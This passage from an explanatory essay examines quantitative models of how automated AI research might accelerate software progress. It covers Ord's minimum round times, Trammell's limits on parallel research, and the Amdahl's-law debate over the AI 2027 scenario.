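R is research effort, and δ sets the speed. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps when people or programs work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1.

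Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half.

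This result depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1.40, doubling the number of simultaneous researchers more than doubles progress, but the growth model behind the equation normally caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. With r unchanged, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 44 months if λ is 0.5.

The equation also has no minimum time for a round. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while a leading model's training run currently takes three months or more. They say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress. Ord (2026) worked out the effect of a minimum time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If the nth round takes time Tₙ, software quality can become infinite at a finite date only if the sum of all the Tₙ is finite and quality has no upper bound.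 The first condition requires rounds to shrink toward zero fast enough, however much quality improves in each round.

Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs that do research repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and so on, with infinitely many complete after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, only five are complete after four years, and speed then grows 16-fold a year.

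A minimum time per round keeps growth from becoming infinite, but growth can still be enormous because each round can bring a larger improvement than the last. If software quality starts at 2 and each three-month round squares it, it reaches 65,536 after a year. Ord calls this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the default for feedback loops with separate rounds.

The minimum could also fall. If algorithms improved ten times faster, the formula for the longest useful run would give 32 days instead of 8.6 months. The shorter run would use about seven-eighths less computation, but algorithms improving at that speed would make up for the loss in about ten weeks. At the latency limit, a 32-day run could still include hundreds of millions of steps. Chan and colleagues add that developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch.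 Months-long training runs are therefore a weaker obstacle than they first appear. Tests that must last for weeks to be informative would be harder to shorten.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation fails when the number of researchers becomes very large. In the equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast whenever λ is above zero. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements over several rounds.

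Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds a quantity that he calls parallelization technology. It covers whatever allows researchers to divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to the factory at once. If X is the amount of research effort available and P the amount that existing technology can put to use, effective research effort is the smaller of the two, min(X, P). There are three cases:

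1. P grows at least as fast as X, and the standard prediction holds.
2. P grows more slowly than X but faster than the technological frontier. Progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
3. P grows only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

The outcome is sensitive to how fast P grows with A. Suppose P is already the smaller quantity and grows as A^0.8. Doubling software quality then raises the usable research effort 1.74-fold, and with Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, a tenfold acceleration takes about 4.6 years instead of one and a half. If the exponent is 0.72, growth is steady and never accelerates.

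According to Trammell, two things keep P finite. First, experiments have serial depth, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any of them shorter. Second, a million AI researchers must avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. This second limit may constrain AI much less than people, because copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately, though their similarity is also a weakness because they tend to share biases. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in P, after which raising it further is a research problem like any other.

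His argument concerns only the number of researchers. Individual AI systems could also become more intelligent or choose better experiments, which would reduce the number of rounds needed.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model many connected fields and get a more explosive result. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. Tasks that remain hard to automate don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads fast enough.

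A limit on parallel research would affect the last part of such a path most. On a simple curve with Chan and colleagues' exponents, the doubling time falls below three months about a year before the singularity. If each round takes at least three months and brings one doubling, the curve is wrong from then on, but the earlier acceleration could still happen. A low P could slow progress much sooner, as soon as the number of AI researchers jumps.

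### The Amdahl's-law debate over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relies on very large speed-ups. Its forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without additional chips, then divided by the speed-up they expected from AI. They thought people would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better. A 25-fold speed-up would cut this to about nine months. People would need another 95 years to reach the next milestone, an AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task. A 250-fold speed-up would cut that to less than five months.

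The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected that AI research consists of many activities, and that the slowest ones limit the speed of the whole. Suppose there are 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI helps little with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 100-fold.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones rule out this situation, because an AI reaches them only when it can do every important research activity at least as well as the best people. If it also thinks 30 times faster, even the ten stubborn activities go 30 times faster, and the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. He thought a convincing objection would have to be about the chips needed for experiments, not about automating the work.

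The critic largely accepted this. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and suggests that the milestones themselves may take longer to reach. The critic still doubts the largest speed-ups. The critic's main open questions are how fast AI improves at messy tasks without clear measures of success, and whether research can accelerate so much while the supply of chips, data and human experts hardly grows.

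Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a way to calculate how much unautomated work matters. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and unlimited copies are available, research capacity is at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers could achieve alone. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task can compensate for less on another. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's limit, so automating 90% of tasks gives at most a tenfold increase. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370.

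More copies cannot replace the ability to do new tasks. Efficiency determines the number of copies, and capability determines the tasks they can do. Progress accelerates without limit only if both improve fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, this happened in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80%. The model does not cover limits on training runs or experiments.

Greenblatt's answer also does not resolve how long experiments take. A researcher who thinks 100 times faster can plan the next experiment sooner, but the training run still takes as long as before. At 25 times the normal pace, a year's worth of progress must fit into 15 days. At 250 times it must fit into 35 hours, and at 2,000 times, the highest speed-up in *AI 2027*, into 4.4 hours. If that progress requires ten experiments in sequence, a 250-fold speed-up leaves 3.5 hours for each.

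Better judgment could reduce the number of experiments researchers need. Greenblatt thought it might make a fixed amount of computation more than 100 times as useful. Researchers could also experiment on small models, which train quickly, but the results can be misleading. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of computation to develop and confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that current benchmarks leave out bottlenecks such as the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change worked.

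### Measuring the returns to more AI researchers

AI systems could soon do the work of a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, that would support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower.

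How much this would speed up research depends on λ. Some forecasting models assume a value of 0.7, which means that doubling the workforce makes progress 1.6 times faster. If the workforce grew 10,000-fold, progress would be about 630 times faster with a λ of 0.7, but only 16 times faster with 0.3. Existing estimates are not reliable enough to show which value is closer. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which leaves out contributions from neighboring fields. Chips also became more plentiful over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from additional computation. The data also cover workforce growth far smaller than 10,000-fold.

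Trammell writes that people have barely studied the limits on parallel research, and he proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. At some population size, additional agents would mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Better coordination software should raise that size, and the size of the increase would show how fast P can grow. The experiment would have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem, since a large population also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

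Trammell also proposes using existing records from programmers' years-long competition to train NanoGPT faster. Researchers could test whether each improvement works without the earlier ones. Those that do could all have come from one round of parallel research, like the separate bits in OneMax. If most improvements help only alongside earlier ones, the progress probably had to happen in sequence, and a larger population of researchers would have saved much less time.
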